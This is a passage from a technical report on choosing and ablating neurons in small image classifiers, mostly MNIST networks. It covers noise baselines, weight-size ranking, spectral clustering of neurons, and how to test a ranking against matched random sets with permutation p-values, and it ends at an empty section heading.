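Meyes and colleagues' 2020 maps of neurons also show how local activation compares with class selectivity. Their three networks each had three convolutional layers of 64 channels and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. The networks reached 99.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST, 95.3 on Kuzushiji-MNIST and 91.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers rescaled the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1, because the raw values differed greatly between layers. They then coloured the maps by activation on one example image, and again by selectivity.

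On Fashion-MNIST, the neurons most active on a picture of trousers formed different clusters from those most selective for trousers. The maps for the other two networks showed similar mismatches. The two scores can disagree because an always-on neuron may be very active on a class and still have low selectivity.

They conclude that no single measure, including activation strength, selectivity and ablation damage, is enough to indicate a neuron's importance. They add that a single ablation cannot distinguish a neuron that matters in itself from one that lies on an important path through the network. Their evidence on activation strength is limited because each map shows the response to only one image. Activation strength averaged over all images of a class might agree better with selectivity, especially for Kuzushiji-MNIST, where characters of the same class can look very different.

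The blog post *Isn't Deactivating Neurons So Good?* describes an informal ablation test of local activation on MNIST. The author trained a four-layer fully connected network to about 97 per cent accuracy, then set to zero the five neurons in the second hidden layer that were most active for sevens. Accuracy on sevens fell by about 6 per cent, while overall accuracy dropped slightly. The author took this as evidence that removing digit-specific neurons has a targeted effect.

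The MNIST test set contains 1,028 sevens, so the fall amounts to roughly 60 images, too many to be a rounding effect. But the post reports no ablation of five random neurons from the same layer. If ablating random sets typically lowers accuracy on sevens by 5 points, the ranking adds almost nothing, and if it lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the ranking accounts for nearly the whole fall. The small change in overall accuracy can't show which is true, because ablation may affect sevens more than other digits. In the MNIST network of Meyes and colleagues, removing a random half of a layer reduced accuracy most on sevens. The five most active neurons may also include always-on neurons, which would be just as active on every other digit.

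### Random pixels as a zero point

Subtracting a neuron's response to meaningless images is one way to deal with always-on neurons. "Noise baseline" has no standard definition either. In this report's terms, the noise reference is a neuron's average activation $\nu_j$ on images of random pixels, and the score for digit *k* is the difference:

$$D_{jk} = \mu_{jk} - \nu_j$$

If a neuron outputs 0.9 on every digit and on noise, its score is zero. Feeding the network noise differs from adding noise to the activations, which partly ablates the neurons.

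The random images should have the same brightness statistics as the digits. With pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), MNIST images have a mean brightness of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. Shuffling the pixels of real digits preserves these values. For a first-layer neuron, the effect of such noise is easy to calculate. If the pixels are independent, with mean *m* and variance *v*, the neuron's weighted sum plus bias has:

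$$\text{mean} = b_j + m\sum_p w_{pj}, \qquad \text{variance} = v\sum_p w_{pj}^2$$

Neither formula depends on where the weights are in the image. Rearranging the weights would leave the noise response almost unchanged but would greatly change the neuron's response to a seven. The difference $D_{jk}$ therefore measures the part of the response that depends on the arrangement of the strokes.

Suppose a neuron's weights add up to −4, their squares add up to 4, and its bias is 0.2. On matched noise, its weighted sum plus bias has a mean of −0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so its average activation after ReLU is about 0.12. If the neuron averages 1.5 on sevens, subtracting the noise average gives it a score of 1.38 for sevens. With unmatched noise, in which every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean falls to −1.8 and the neuron almost always outputs zero. The noise average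 is then close to zero, so subtracting it barely changes the score.

Shuffling puts bright pixels in the corners, where MNIST digits have none. A black pixel enters the network as zero, so if a pixel is black in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. These untrained weights then affect the noise reference. The experimenter can avoid this problem by filling each pixel with the value at the same position in a different, randomly chosen digit. The corners then stay black, but the noise looks more like an average digit.

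The closest published use of random images is by Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They fed a million random images to a convolutional MNIST network with 99.2 per cent accuracy and recorded the average responses of single neurons. To reconstruct what each neuron detects, they averaged the noise images, weighting each by the neuron's activation. They did not use the responses to rank neurons.

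Borji and Lin's results show that noise is not a neutral input. When they averaged the noise images that the network assigned to each digit, the averages for zero to seven were easy to recognize. Used as templates, the ten averages classified 25.8 per cent of real test digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The network classified most of the noise images as eights, so neurons that support the answer "eight" are likely to be active on noise, and subtracting the noise reference would lower their rank.

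A black image is a simpler reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses one for MNIST because the background of the digits is black, and suggests trying several references in some cases. With a black image, a first-layer neuron's reference activation is its bias, or zero if the bias is negative. For the neuron described above, the reference activation is 0.2 instead of 0.12. A neuron that responds equally to any pen stroke but not to noise scores high for all ten digits, so neither reference shows whether a neuron distinguishes between digits. No published MNIST experiment seems to have ranked neurons by their difference from noise and then ablated them, so it is unknown whether this ranking beats random selection.

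### The size of a neuron's weights

A neuron's weight size is usually the sum of the absolute values or squares of its incoming weights. The sum of squares also determines the spread of a first-layer neuron's response to noise, as the variance formula above shows. Weight size has the same scale problem as activation strength, because the rescaling that multiplies a neuron's activations by 10 also multiplies its incoming weights by 10. It also counts the weights on pixels that are always black, even though those weights don't affect the neuron's response to any digit.

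*NISP* (2017) compared pruning by weight size with random pruning in two convolutional image classifiers. It scored the neurons in a late layer by the sum of their absolute incoming weights, passed those scores back to earlier layers, then pruned and retrained the networks. This lost less accuracy than random pruning, but more than a method that scored the late-layer neurons by feature ranking. Gutknecht and colleagues found a positive but uneven relationship between outgoing weights and damage within the layers of small MNIST networks. Meyes and colleagues cite their own 2019 experiments as evidence that the change in a neuron's incoming weights during training is more informative than their size.

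Much of the evidence for ranking by weight size comes from removing individual weights. In *Small Contributions, Small Networks*, Hussien, Afifi and colleagues (2024) removed half the weights of a fully connected MNIST network in steps, retraining for one pass after each step. Accuracy was 97.02 per cent before removal and 97.3 to 98.1 per cent after removing the smallest weights first, depending on the size of the steps. With random removal, it fell to 93.2 per cent with the largest steps and 9.8 per cent with the smallest.

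That last figure is a reason for caution about the random control. Exactly 9.8 per cent of MNIST test images are zeros, so the network was probably classifying every image as a zero. Removing a random half of the weights should not make the output independent of the image. Smaller steps also allow more retraining, which improved the results of removing the smallest weights. The random runs may have removed more weights than intended. The reported gap between the two methods is therefore probably too large, although small weights may still be safer to remove than random ones.

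### Large weights and damaging weights

Chen and colleagues tested the assumption behind this practice in July 2026, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They ranked all the weights by size, then again by how much setting each one to zero affected accuracy. At most about 25 per cent of the largest tenth were also in the most damaging tenth. Two unrelated rankings would share 10 per cent, so ranking by size did better than chance but missed most of the damaging weights.

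The true overlap may be higher. The researchers acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. With 6,000 test images, the smallest possible change is one image, or 0.017 percentage points, so many weights must tie. The order among tied weights is arbitrary, which moves the measured overlap towards 10 per cent.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues disturbed a tenth of the weights at a time, by adding or subtracting a constant or by scaling the weights up or down. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

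| Disturbance | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Multiplying and dividing change large weights more than small ones, so the first two rows are the fairer comparison. Even in those rows, disturbing the largest tenth of weights did five to seven times as much damage as disturbing a random tenth. Differences between layers may explain some of this gap. Weights tend to be larger in early layers, where each neuron has fewer inputs, and a random tenth comes mostly from the later layers, which contain most of the weights. Drawing the random weights from each layer in the same proportions as the largest weights would separate the effect of size from the effect of layer.

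The Mini-ImageNet results are harder to use. In one row, three groups of smaller weights each show a loss of 21.4 points, more than the 15.7 for the largest tenth. Other rows give losses of up to 72, which the study labels as percentage points. That label cannot be right, because Chen and colleagues plot the network's accuracy on a scale that ends near 40 per cent.

The study is also inconsistent about how much accuracy the networks lose when the largest tenth of their weights is removed and they are retrained. The summary gives a loss of 10 to 20 per cent, but in the detailed results the two deeper networks stay near chance on CIFAR-10, at about 10 per cent accuracy. LeNet also lost accuracy but stayed above chance. Retraining restored the networks after any other tenth was removed, sometimes to above their original accuracy. Each tenth contains the same number of weights, so the number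 removed cannot by itself explain the lasting damage.

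## Clustering neurons and choosing groups

The rankings so far score each neuron separately. Clustering instead puts similar neurons in the same group. This helps with redundancy, because the experimenter can ablate interchangeable neurons together. But clustering doesn't produce a ranking, so the experimenter needs a second rule to decide which neurons to remove or study.

Ablating a whole cluster tests whether its neurons share a function that the network needs. Keeping one representative of each cluster and ablating the rest tests redundancy, because accuracy should hardly change if the representative carries the same information as the neurons removed. With the two duplicate seven detectors described earlier and a threshold of 0.5, ablating both makes the network miss every seven, but ablating only one does not reduce accuracy.

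Clusters can be ranked by how much damage ablating each one causes. Larger clusters will tend to rank higher because they contain more neurons, so each cluster needs to be compared with equally large random sets of neurons.

### From a trained network to clusters

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters in MNIST networks and in larger image classifiers. They formed the clusters in four steps:

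1. They measured how strongly each pair of neurons is linked. One version used the absolute value of the weight connecting the two neurons. The other used the squared Spearman correlation between their activations on a validation set, taken before ReLU.
2. They treated the network as a graph, with a point for every neuron and a line for every link.
3. They applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
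4. They split every cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They call the part of a cluster that lies in one layer a subcluster.

In a fully connected network, weights join only neurons in adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer end up in the same cluster if they connect strongly to the same neurons in adjacent layers. Both versions ignore signs, so with correlations, a neuron active only on sevens and one active on everything except sevens count as closely linked. Hod and colleagues also repeated each version one layer at a time, using only that layer's links to adjacent layers.

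Spectral clustering looks for the division with the lowest normalized cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac12 \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_c, \overline{X_c})}{\text{vol}(X_c)}$$

Here $W(X_c, \overline{X_c})$ is the total strength of the links between cluster $c$ and all other neurons, and $\text{vol}(X_c)$ is the sum of each clustered neuron's total link strength. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a link of 0.9, neurons 3 and 4 have a link of 0.8, and every other pair has a link of 0.05. The clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} give a normalized cut of 0.11, while {1, 3} and {2, 4} give 0.95. Splitting off neuron 1 alone gives 0.68, because all of a lone neuron's links leave its cluster.

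A real network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so the method solves an easier approximation of the problem. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths, uses them as coordinates for the neurons, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

### How many clusters, and similar in what way

Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for their smaller networks. When they tried 8 and 12 on a CIFAR-10 network, most of their conclusions stayed the same. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) points out that nobody knows the right number of clusters beforehand, and builds a tree in which small clusters join into larger ones, so the experimenter can choose a level of detail afterwards.

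Another approach lets the data determine the number. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, looked for the division of each layer with the highest modularity score, which can be written as:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right)$$

The term $e_c$ is the share of the layer's total similarity between neurons that lies inside cluster *c*. The term $a_c$ is the share that belongs to the cluster's neurons when each pair's similarity is divided equally between the two neurons, and $a_c^2$ is the share that would lie inside the cluster by chance. For the four neurons above, a single cluster scores 0, the two natural pairs score 0.39, and four separate neurons score −0.25, so the method chooses two clusters. In hidden layers of 64 neurons, Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six clusters.

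They applied this method to 249 MNIST networks with two such layers and compared several definitions of similarity. Some definitions are based on how neurons respond to inputs, such as whether their activations vary together across images, while others are based on neurons' effects, such as whether changing their activations shifts the network's outputs in similar ways. The two kinds of definition produced clusters that agreed little, in both trained and untrained networks. Neurons that respond to the same images may therefore affect the network's outputs differently.

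The definition of a cluster should depend on what the clusters are for. Similar activations are enough for finding redundant neurons, because the experimenter can correct for differences in the outgoing weights. Similar effects may be a better guide for finding neurons that do a job together. Lange and colleagues found that training with dropout made clusters much sharper, apparently by turning groups of neurons into near-copies of each other. They had expected dropout to spread functions over many neurons and blur the clusters.

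*NeurFlow* (2025) groups image-model neurons that respond to similar visual concepts. With the maps by Meyes and colleagues described earlier, the viewer picks out clusters by eye.

### Merging neurons with similar activations

An older rule, called distinctiveness, finds redundant neurons without forming full clusters. Caelli, in *Neural Network Reduction*, takes it from a 1991 paper by Gedeon and Harris. The rule lists each neuron's activations on all the training images as a vector and measures the angle between every two vectors. For sigmoid neurons, it first subtracts 0.5 from every activation so that the angles can range from 0 to 180 degrees:

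$$\cos\theta_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i (t_{ij}-0.5)(t_{im}-0.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_{ij}-0.5)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_{im}-0.5)^2}}$$

If the angle is below about 15 degrees, the rule removes one neuron and adds its weights to the other's. This does not change the network's output if the neurons are identical and the added weights are the outgoing ones, since $w_j t + w_m t = (w_j + w_m)\,t$. If the angle is at least 165 degrees, the rule treats the neurons as complementary and removes both.

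Removing both is riskier. If one neuron outputs $t$ and the other outputs $1-t$, their combined contribution to a neuron in the next layer is:

$$w_j t + w_m(1-t) = w_m + (w_j - w_m)\,t$$

This is constant only if the two outgoing weights are equal. Otherwise, removing both neurons discards information that one of them could have kept. In Caelli's worked example with six neurons, neurons 1 and 4 are 8.4 degrees apart and neurons 5 and 6 are 7.3 degrees apart, so the rule would merge each pair. But neurons 1 and 5 are 176.5 degrees apart, so the rule would then remove the neurons left from both merges, eliminating all four.

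Caelli tested the rule on a convolutional MNIST network, in a fully connected layer of 110 sigmoid neurons. The standard thresholds removed nothing, because the angles ranged only from about 40 to 150 degrees. Caelli then loosened the thresholds, retraining the network for one pass after each removal and averaging the accuracy over ten runs:

| Merge below | Remove both above | Neurons left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
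|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 165° | 110 | 98.46% | 98.46% |
| 40° | 165° | 108–110 | 98.48% | 98.47% |
| 40° | 150° | 104–107 | 98.48% | 98.52% |
| 40° | 135° | 94–100 | 98.43% | 98.45% |
| 55° | 135° | 51–64 | 98.35% | 97.9% |
| 70° | 135° | 14–22 | 98.42% | 92.36% |

Removing nearly half of the network's neurons lowered accuracy by less than half a point, but this is weak evidence that those neurons were redundant. A perfect seven detector and a perfect three detector are only about 53 degrees apart on this measure, because both are off for 80 per cent of the images. A threshold of 55 degrees would merge them, and retraining would have to repair the damage. Caelli reports no comparison with removing the same number of neurons at random, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed.

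Bai, in *Network Reduction on Neural Network Classifier*, compared the neurons' weights instead of their activations. With retraining, a small convolutional network kept about 95 per cent accuracy on MNIST after losing 70 per cent of its parameters. Comparing weights requires no images, but it can miss redundant neurons, because two neurons may respond alike to every digit even though their weights differ, for example on pixels that are always black.

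### Testing clusters against random sets

Hod and colleagues included a random comparison. For each condition, they trained five MNIST networks of each of two designs. The fully connected design had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and reached about 98 per cent accuracy. The convolutional design had three layers of 64 channels and a final fully connected layer, and reached just over 99 per cent. They left that final layer out of the clustering.

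They ablated each subcluster by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero, and recorded the drop in test accuracy. They did the same for 19 random sets with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They skipped single-neuron subclusters and those that filled a whole layer. A later section discusses how many random draws such a test needs.

With 19 random sets, a subcluster can take any of 20 places. If it does more damage than all 19, its percentile *p* is 0.025. If one random set does more damage, *p* is 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all *n* subclusters in a network:

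$$F = -\frac1n \sum_{s=1}^{n} \ln p_s$$

If clustering were no better than random selection, all 20 places would be equally likely and *F* would average 0.98. A higher value means that unusually damaging subclusters are more common than expected by chance. Low percentiles raise *F* much more than high ones, since a subcluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum and one in last place adds only 0.03.

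The effect measure is meant to describe the typical subcluster. It averages the following quantity, where *x* is the subcluster's damage and $\mu$ is the mean damage from its random sets:

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

A value of 1 means equal damage, 0 means that the subcluster does none, and values approach 2 as its damage becomes much greater than that of the random sets. Hod and colleagues used the same two statistics for class range, which is the largest drop in accuracy on any digit minus the smallest. A group of neurons that serves one digit should have a large class range. These are the MNIST results:

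| Network | Links | Clustering | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Weights | Whole network | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| Fully connected | Weights | By layer | 2.05 | 1.061 | 0.91 | 0.676 |
| Fully connected | Activations | Whole network | 1.46 | 0.883 | 1.00 | 0.646 |
| Fully connected | Activations | By layer | 1.69 | 0.929 | 1.03 | 0.687 |
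| Convolutional | Weights | Whole network | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| Convolutional | Weights | By layer | 1.10 | 0.814 | 0.94 | 0.635 |
| Convolutional | Activations | Whole network | 1.73 | 1.078 | 0.70 | 0.543 |
| Convolutional | Activations | By layer | 1.46 | 0.939 | 0.92 | 0.625 |

For the drop in overall accuracy, seven of the eight Fisher statistics are significantly above chance. The exception is the statistic for the convolutional network clustered by weights one layer at a time. Only one effect measure, 1.123, is more than two standard errors above 1, and five are below 1.

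### Important more often, but not on average

Both results can hold if some subclusters are very damaging and others do almost nothing. Suppose half the subclusters do twice the average random damage and rank first, and the other half do none and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is only 0.67. Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a success even when the effect measure is low, because the clustering has still found some groups worth studying.

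The average damage in this example is the same as for random sets, although the effect measure is well below 1. The measure rises less for extra damage than it falls for an equal shortfall, so any spread in damage lowers it. Even random sets would average below 1 if their damage varied. The values between 0.81 and 0.94 in the table therefore don't show that clusters did less total damage than random sets.

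The study does not establish why ablating some subclusters does so much damage. Clustering might simply separate heavily used neurons from nearly unused ones, while most random sets contain a mixture. Comparing each subcluster with random sets that have similar activation strength or weight size would test this.

Near-copies are another possible cause, because ablating a cluster of copies removes them all, while ablating a random set usually leaves some behind. Hod and colleagues argue that copies cannot be the whole explanation. Activation-based clustering should find copies more easily than weight-based clustering, but ablating its clusters was not reliably more damaging. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a weight penalty, which should contain fewer copies. In these networks, the Fisher statistic for overall damage rose for both kinds of activation-based clustering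 but fell for both kinds of weight-based clustering, which only partly supports their argument.

### Coherent without belonging to one digit

None of the MNIST Fisher statistics for class range is significantly above chance, so they give no sign that subclusters specialize in particular digits. Hod and colleagues then looked for other features that a subcluster's neurons might share. For each subcluster, they generated an image by adjusting the pixels to maximize the sum of the absolute values of its neurons before ReLU. The sum they reached is the visualization score. A high score means one image can strongly affect the whole group.

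They also gave each image to the network and measured the entropy of the network's ten digit probabilities. Low entropy means that the network assigns most of the probability to one digit, so here an effect measure below 1 indicates coherence.

| Network | Links | Clustering | Visualization score: Fisher | Visualization score: effect | Output entropy: Fisher | Output entropy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
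| Fully connected | Weights | Whole network | 1.32 | 1.003 | 0.92 | 1.105 |
| Fully connected | Weights | By layer | 1.21 | 1.024 | 1.23 | 0.931 |
| Fully connected | Activations | Whole network | 1.34 | 1.020 | 1.15 | 0.997 |
| Fully connected | Activations | By layer | 1.36 | 1.026 | 1.12 | 1.011 |
| Convolutional | Weights | Whole network | 1.10 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 1.026 |
| Convolutional | Weights | By layer | 1.02 | 1.004 | 0.99 | 1.007 |
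| Convolutional | Activations | Whole network | 1.09 | 0.933 | 0.90 | 1.025 |
| Convolutional | Activations | By layer | 1.05 | 0.925 | 0.98 | 0.970 |

In the fully connected networks, all four Fisher statistics for the visualization score are significant, but even the largest effect measure corresponds to a score only about 5 per cent higher than for random sets. None is significant in the convolutional networks. The method itself also produces part of the result for activation-based clusters, because neurons with correlated activations tend to respond to the same images. The entropy results for the fully connected networks include a few borderline signs of class coherence, and only clustering by weights one layer at a time has an effect measure clearly below 1.

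A group of neurons can be coherent without being specific to one digit, because hidden neurons often detect parts of digits. Neurons that respond to a closed loop, for example, could help the network recognize zeros, sixes, eights and nines, and ablating them would harm accuracy on all four. Hod and colleagues studied networks trained on images of two narrow digits side by side, where the label was the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. If every digit is equally common, one half alone gives no information about the label, so these clusters were coherent but not specific to any class.

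### Tests since 2025

No study since 2025 seems to have repeated this comparison with random sets on MNIST, but related work gives reason to doubt how separate such groups are. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied spectral clustering to a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the share of total squared weight that lay inside clusters. With two clusters, the share was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Clusters may therefore be important but too dependent on each other to study in isolation.

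Golechha and colleagues also trained networks to keep strong weights inside four predefined groups. They tested each network with one group ablated at a time, then with only that group left intact. Some groups were necessary and sufficient for a class, such as trucks, which seems to conflict with the lack of class coherence in the earlier study. But they found similar specialization in networks trained normally, and concluded that the extra training had not made the groups more specialized.

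Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that even groups with few connections between them need not specialize. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, gave each module its own MNIST digit, and set a task that required the modules to share information about whether the digits were odd or even. Ablation and probing both showed only weak specialization when the modules had about a ninth of the possible connections between them. Specialization rose sharply only when almost all of those connections were gone.

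*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, August 2026) divided a hidden layer into four groups in classifiers that sort photographs into 100 classes. In an ordinary network, knowing which group was most active gave 0.05 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 2. Training for strong weights inside groups raised this to 0.07 bits. It reached 0.94 bits when the groups competed during training, with only the most active group passing on its output.

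Their ablations show why class-specific damage needs a control. They assigned each class to the group most often selected for it, then ablated the groups one at a time. In the second hidden layer of the ordinary network, where the groups were arbitrary, accuracy fell by 32.2 points on a group's own classes and 21.6 points on the others. That 10.6-point gap was almost as large as the 11.0-point gap in the network trained with competition. Competition made a clearer difference in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points with it and 6.8 points without it.

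## Comparing a ranking with random selection

Ablating ten neurons usually does some damage, whether they are the top ten in a ranking or chosen at random. To test the ranking, the experimenter ablates many random sets of ten and counts how many do at least as much damage as the top ten.

### The procedure

1. Choose the number of neurons to ablate, the replacement value and the measure of damage before seeing any results.
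2. Score the neurons, ablate the top-ranked set and measure the damage on separate test images.
3. Draw many matched random sets, each with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. Ablate them in the same way and measure the damage on the same test images.
4. Count the random sets that do at least as much damage as the selected set.
5. Repeat the test on several networks trained from different random starting weights.
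6. Correct the results for the number of criteria tried.

The first step prevents the experimenter from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. Someone who tries sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 neurons and reports only the size with the largest gap has given the ranking four chances to beat random selection.

The random sets should be drawn from the whole layer, including the selected neurons. Otherwise they consist entirely of lower-ranked neurons, and a random draw could never produce the selected set. Some overlap between the random and selected sets is normal, but a large overlap makes the test less sensitive. In a layer of 100 neurons, a random set of 80 shares an average of 64 neurons with a selected set of 80. If both sets have 10 neurons, they share an average of one.

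### From a count to a p-value

Suppose that *b* of the *N* random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set. The p-value is:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N}$$

If the ranking is no better than chance, the selected set is like another random set, so it is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places when it and the *N* random sets are ordered by damage. If 12 of 999 random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, *p* is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. With 19 random sets, *p* cannot go below 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 random sets, and 0.001 requires at least 999. Hod and colleagues used only 19 random sets for each group of neurons, but they combined the results from many groups.

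Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that a test produces too many false positives if its p-value is *b*/*N*, the share of random sets that match the selected one. With 20 random sets, *b*/*N* is 0.05 or less when *b* is 0 or 1. Those are two of 21 equally likely results, so a useless ranking passes the test 9.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. The share can also be exactly zero, and a zero stays significant however strictly the experimenter corrects for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each would give about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. Testing thousands of neurons or clusters would cause the same problem.

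*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula for draws that are all different and do not include the original selection. If draws can repeat, the formula gives a slightly higher p-value than the exact one, so the test is conservative. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons from a layer of 100, so repeats hardly matter there. A layer of five neurons has only ten possible pairs, so the experimenter can test them all.

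More draws make the p-value more precise. If 5 per cent of all possible sets do as much damage as the selected one, 19 draws will include none of them 38 per cent of the time. With 999 draws, the p-value will usually fall between about 0.036 and 0.064.

The test of a selected set against random sets depends on how much individual random sets vary. The standard error of the random average shrinks with more draws, so using it as the measure of spread can make a small advantage look significant. Suppose that random sets lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the selected set lowers it by 6. After 100 draws, the standard error is 0.3, so the selected set lies more than three standard errors above the random average. But if the damage follows a bell curve, about 37 per cent of random sets do at least as much damage as the selected one.

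Reports should give the damage from the selected set and the average and spread for the random sets as well as the p-value, because the p-value does not measure the size of the advantage. In a wide layer where all random sets do nearly the same damage, a selected set that does only half a percentage point more may have a very low p-value.

### A worked example with five neurons

This invented network decides whether an image shows a seven. Images 1 to 4 are sevens and images 5 to 8 are other digits.

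| Neuron | Output on images 1–4 | Output on images 5–8 | Correlation with seven | On/off entropy (bits) | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | −0.38 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

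D never changes, so its correlation is undefined, and the table lists its score as zero. The network labels an image "seven" if A + B + D is greater than 7.5. The sum is 10 for the sevens and 6 for the other digits, so the intact network classifies all eight images correctly.

Ablating A alone does not reduce accuracy. The sums become 8 for sevens and 6 for other images with zero ablation, and 9 and 7 with mean ablation, so only the sevens exceed 7.5 in both cases. Ablating both A and B, the top pair by correlation, reduces accuracy to 50 per cent. With zero ablation, the sum is 6 for every image, so the network never answers "seven". With mean ablation, the sum is 8 for every image, so the network always answers "seven".

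The ten possible pairs give these accuracies:

| Pair ablated | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% |
| D and any other neuron (4 pairs) | 50% | 100% |
| Any other pair (5 pairs) | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all 10 pairs | 75% | 95% |

Ablating neurons A and B reduces accuracy to 50 per cent with both zero and mean ablation. With zero ablation, five of the ten pairs do this much damage, so the p-value for A and B is 0.5. With mean ablation, only the pair A and B does any damage, so the p-value is 0.1. That is the lowest value possible with ten pairs, so even a perfect choice cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 level in such a small network.

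The difference comes from D, which carries no information about the digit. Setting D to zero subtracts 6 from every sum, so the network never outputs "seven", but replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Ablating D and C, the top pair by mean activation, therefore does as much damage as ablating A and B under zero ablation, and none under mean ablation.

Neurons A, B and C tie for first place by entropy, and only one of the three pairs among them does any damage when ablated. If the experimenter breaks the tie at random, accuracy after ablation averages 83 per cent under both zero and mean ablation. Entropy is therefore worse than random selection at finding damaging pairs under zero ablation, where random pairs average 75 per cent, and better under mean ablation, where they average 95 per cent.

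### Dead neurons, unmatched layers and single draws

Adding dead neurons to the pool can make a ranking look better. Suppose the same network also has five neurons that output zero on every image, so there are now 45 possible pairs. With mean ablation, A and B are still the only damaging pair, but their p-value falls from 0.1 to 0.022. With zero ablation, it falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The network's answers and the top pair have not changed, but more of the random pairs now contain dead neurons.

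Beating random draws from such a pool may only mean that the ranking avoids dead neurons. To test for more, the experimenter should exclude dead neurons from both the ranking and the random draws. Excluding D as well, because its output is constant, would leave only A, B, C and E, and A and B would then be the only damaging pair with either replacement. Excluding constant neurons makes sense when the aim is to find neurons that carry information about the image, but it misses any constant neuron whose loss would disrupt the network.

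A similar problem arises when the random set is drawn from different layers than the ranked set. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and another of 20, and the ten top-ranked neurons are all in the smaller layer. A random set of ten from the whole network contains, on average, fewer than one neuron from that layer. Removing almost any ten neurons from the smaller layer might do more damage than removing such a set, because it halves a narrow layer. Random sets of ten drawn only from the smaller layer also halve it, so comparing against them tests whether the top-ranked neurons matter more than others in the same layer.

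The effect was large in the MNIST dropout networks of Amjad and colleagues, even though their layers had equal widths. In those networks, a ranking that simply favored the first layer would appear to do much better than random selection if the random sets were not matched by layer.

A single random draw is also unreliable. In the five-neuron network with zero ablation, one random pair has an even chance of matching the damage from A and B, so the comparison shows either no gap or a gap of 50 points. The p-value from a single draw cannot be below 0.5. *A novel channel pruning method for deep neural network compression* (2018) shows the same problem in a trained network. It compared ways of choosing channels to remove without retraining, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Results from random selection varied considerably, and ranking by the sum of the weights did even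 worse than it.

### Several networks and several criteria

Drawing 1,000 random sets from one network gives a precise result for that network only. To find out whether a criterion works for a kind of network, the experimenter has to train several and compare the selected set with the random sets in each. If the criterion is useless, the selected set has about an even chance of doing more damage than the median random set in any one network. It would do so in all of five networks about 3 per cent of the time, and in all of ten about 0.1 per cent. Amjad and colleagues averaged their random-order curves over many networks to avoid relying on a single one.

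Trying more criteria raises the risk of a false positive. Testing five criteria with two set sizes and two replacement values makes 20 tests. If none of the criteria works and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one p-value will be 0.05 or less. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 here. No result can then be significant with fewer than 399 random sets. Hod and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

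If two criteria both beat random selection, the experimenter should directly compare the damage from ablating the neurons each one selects in each network. Their p-values against random selection may be 0.04 and 0.06 without any meaningful difference between the criteria.

### Choosing which MNIST neurons to keep

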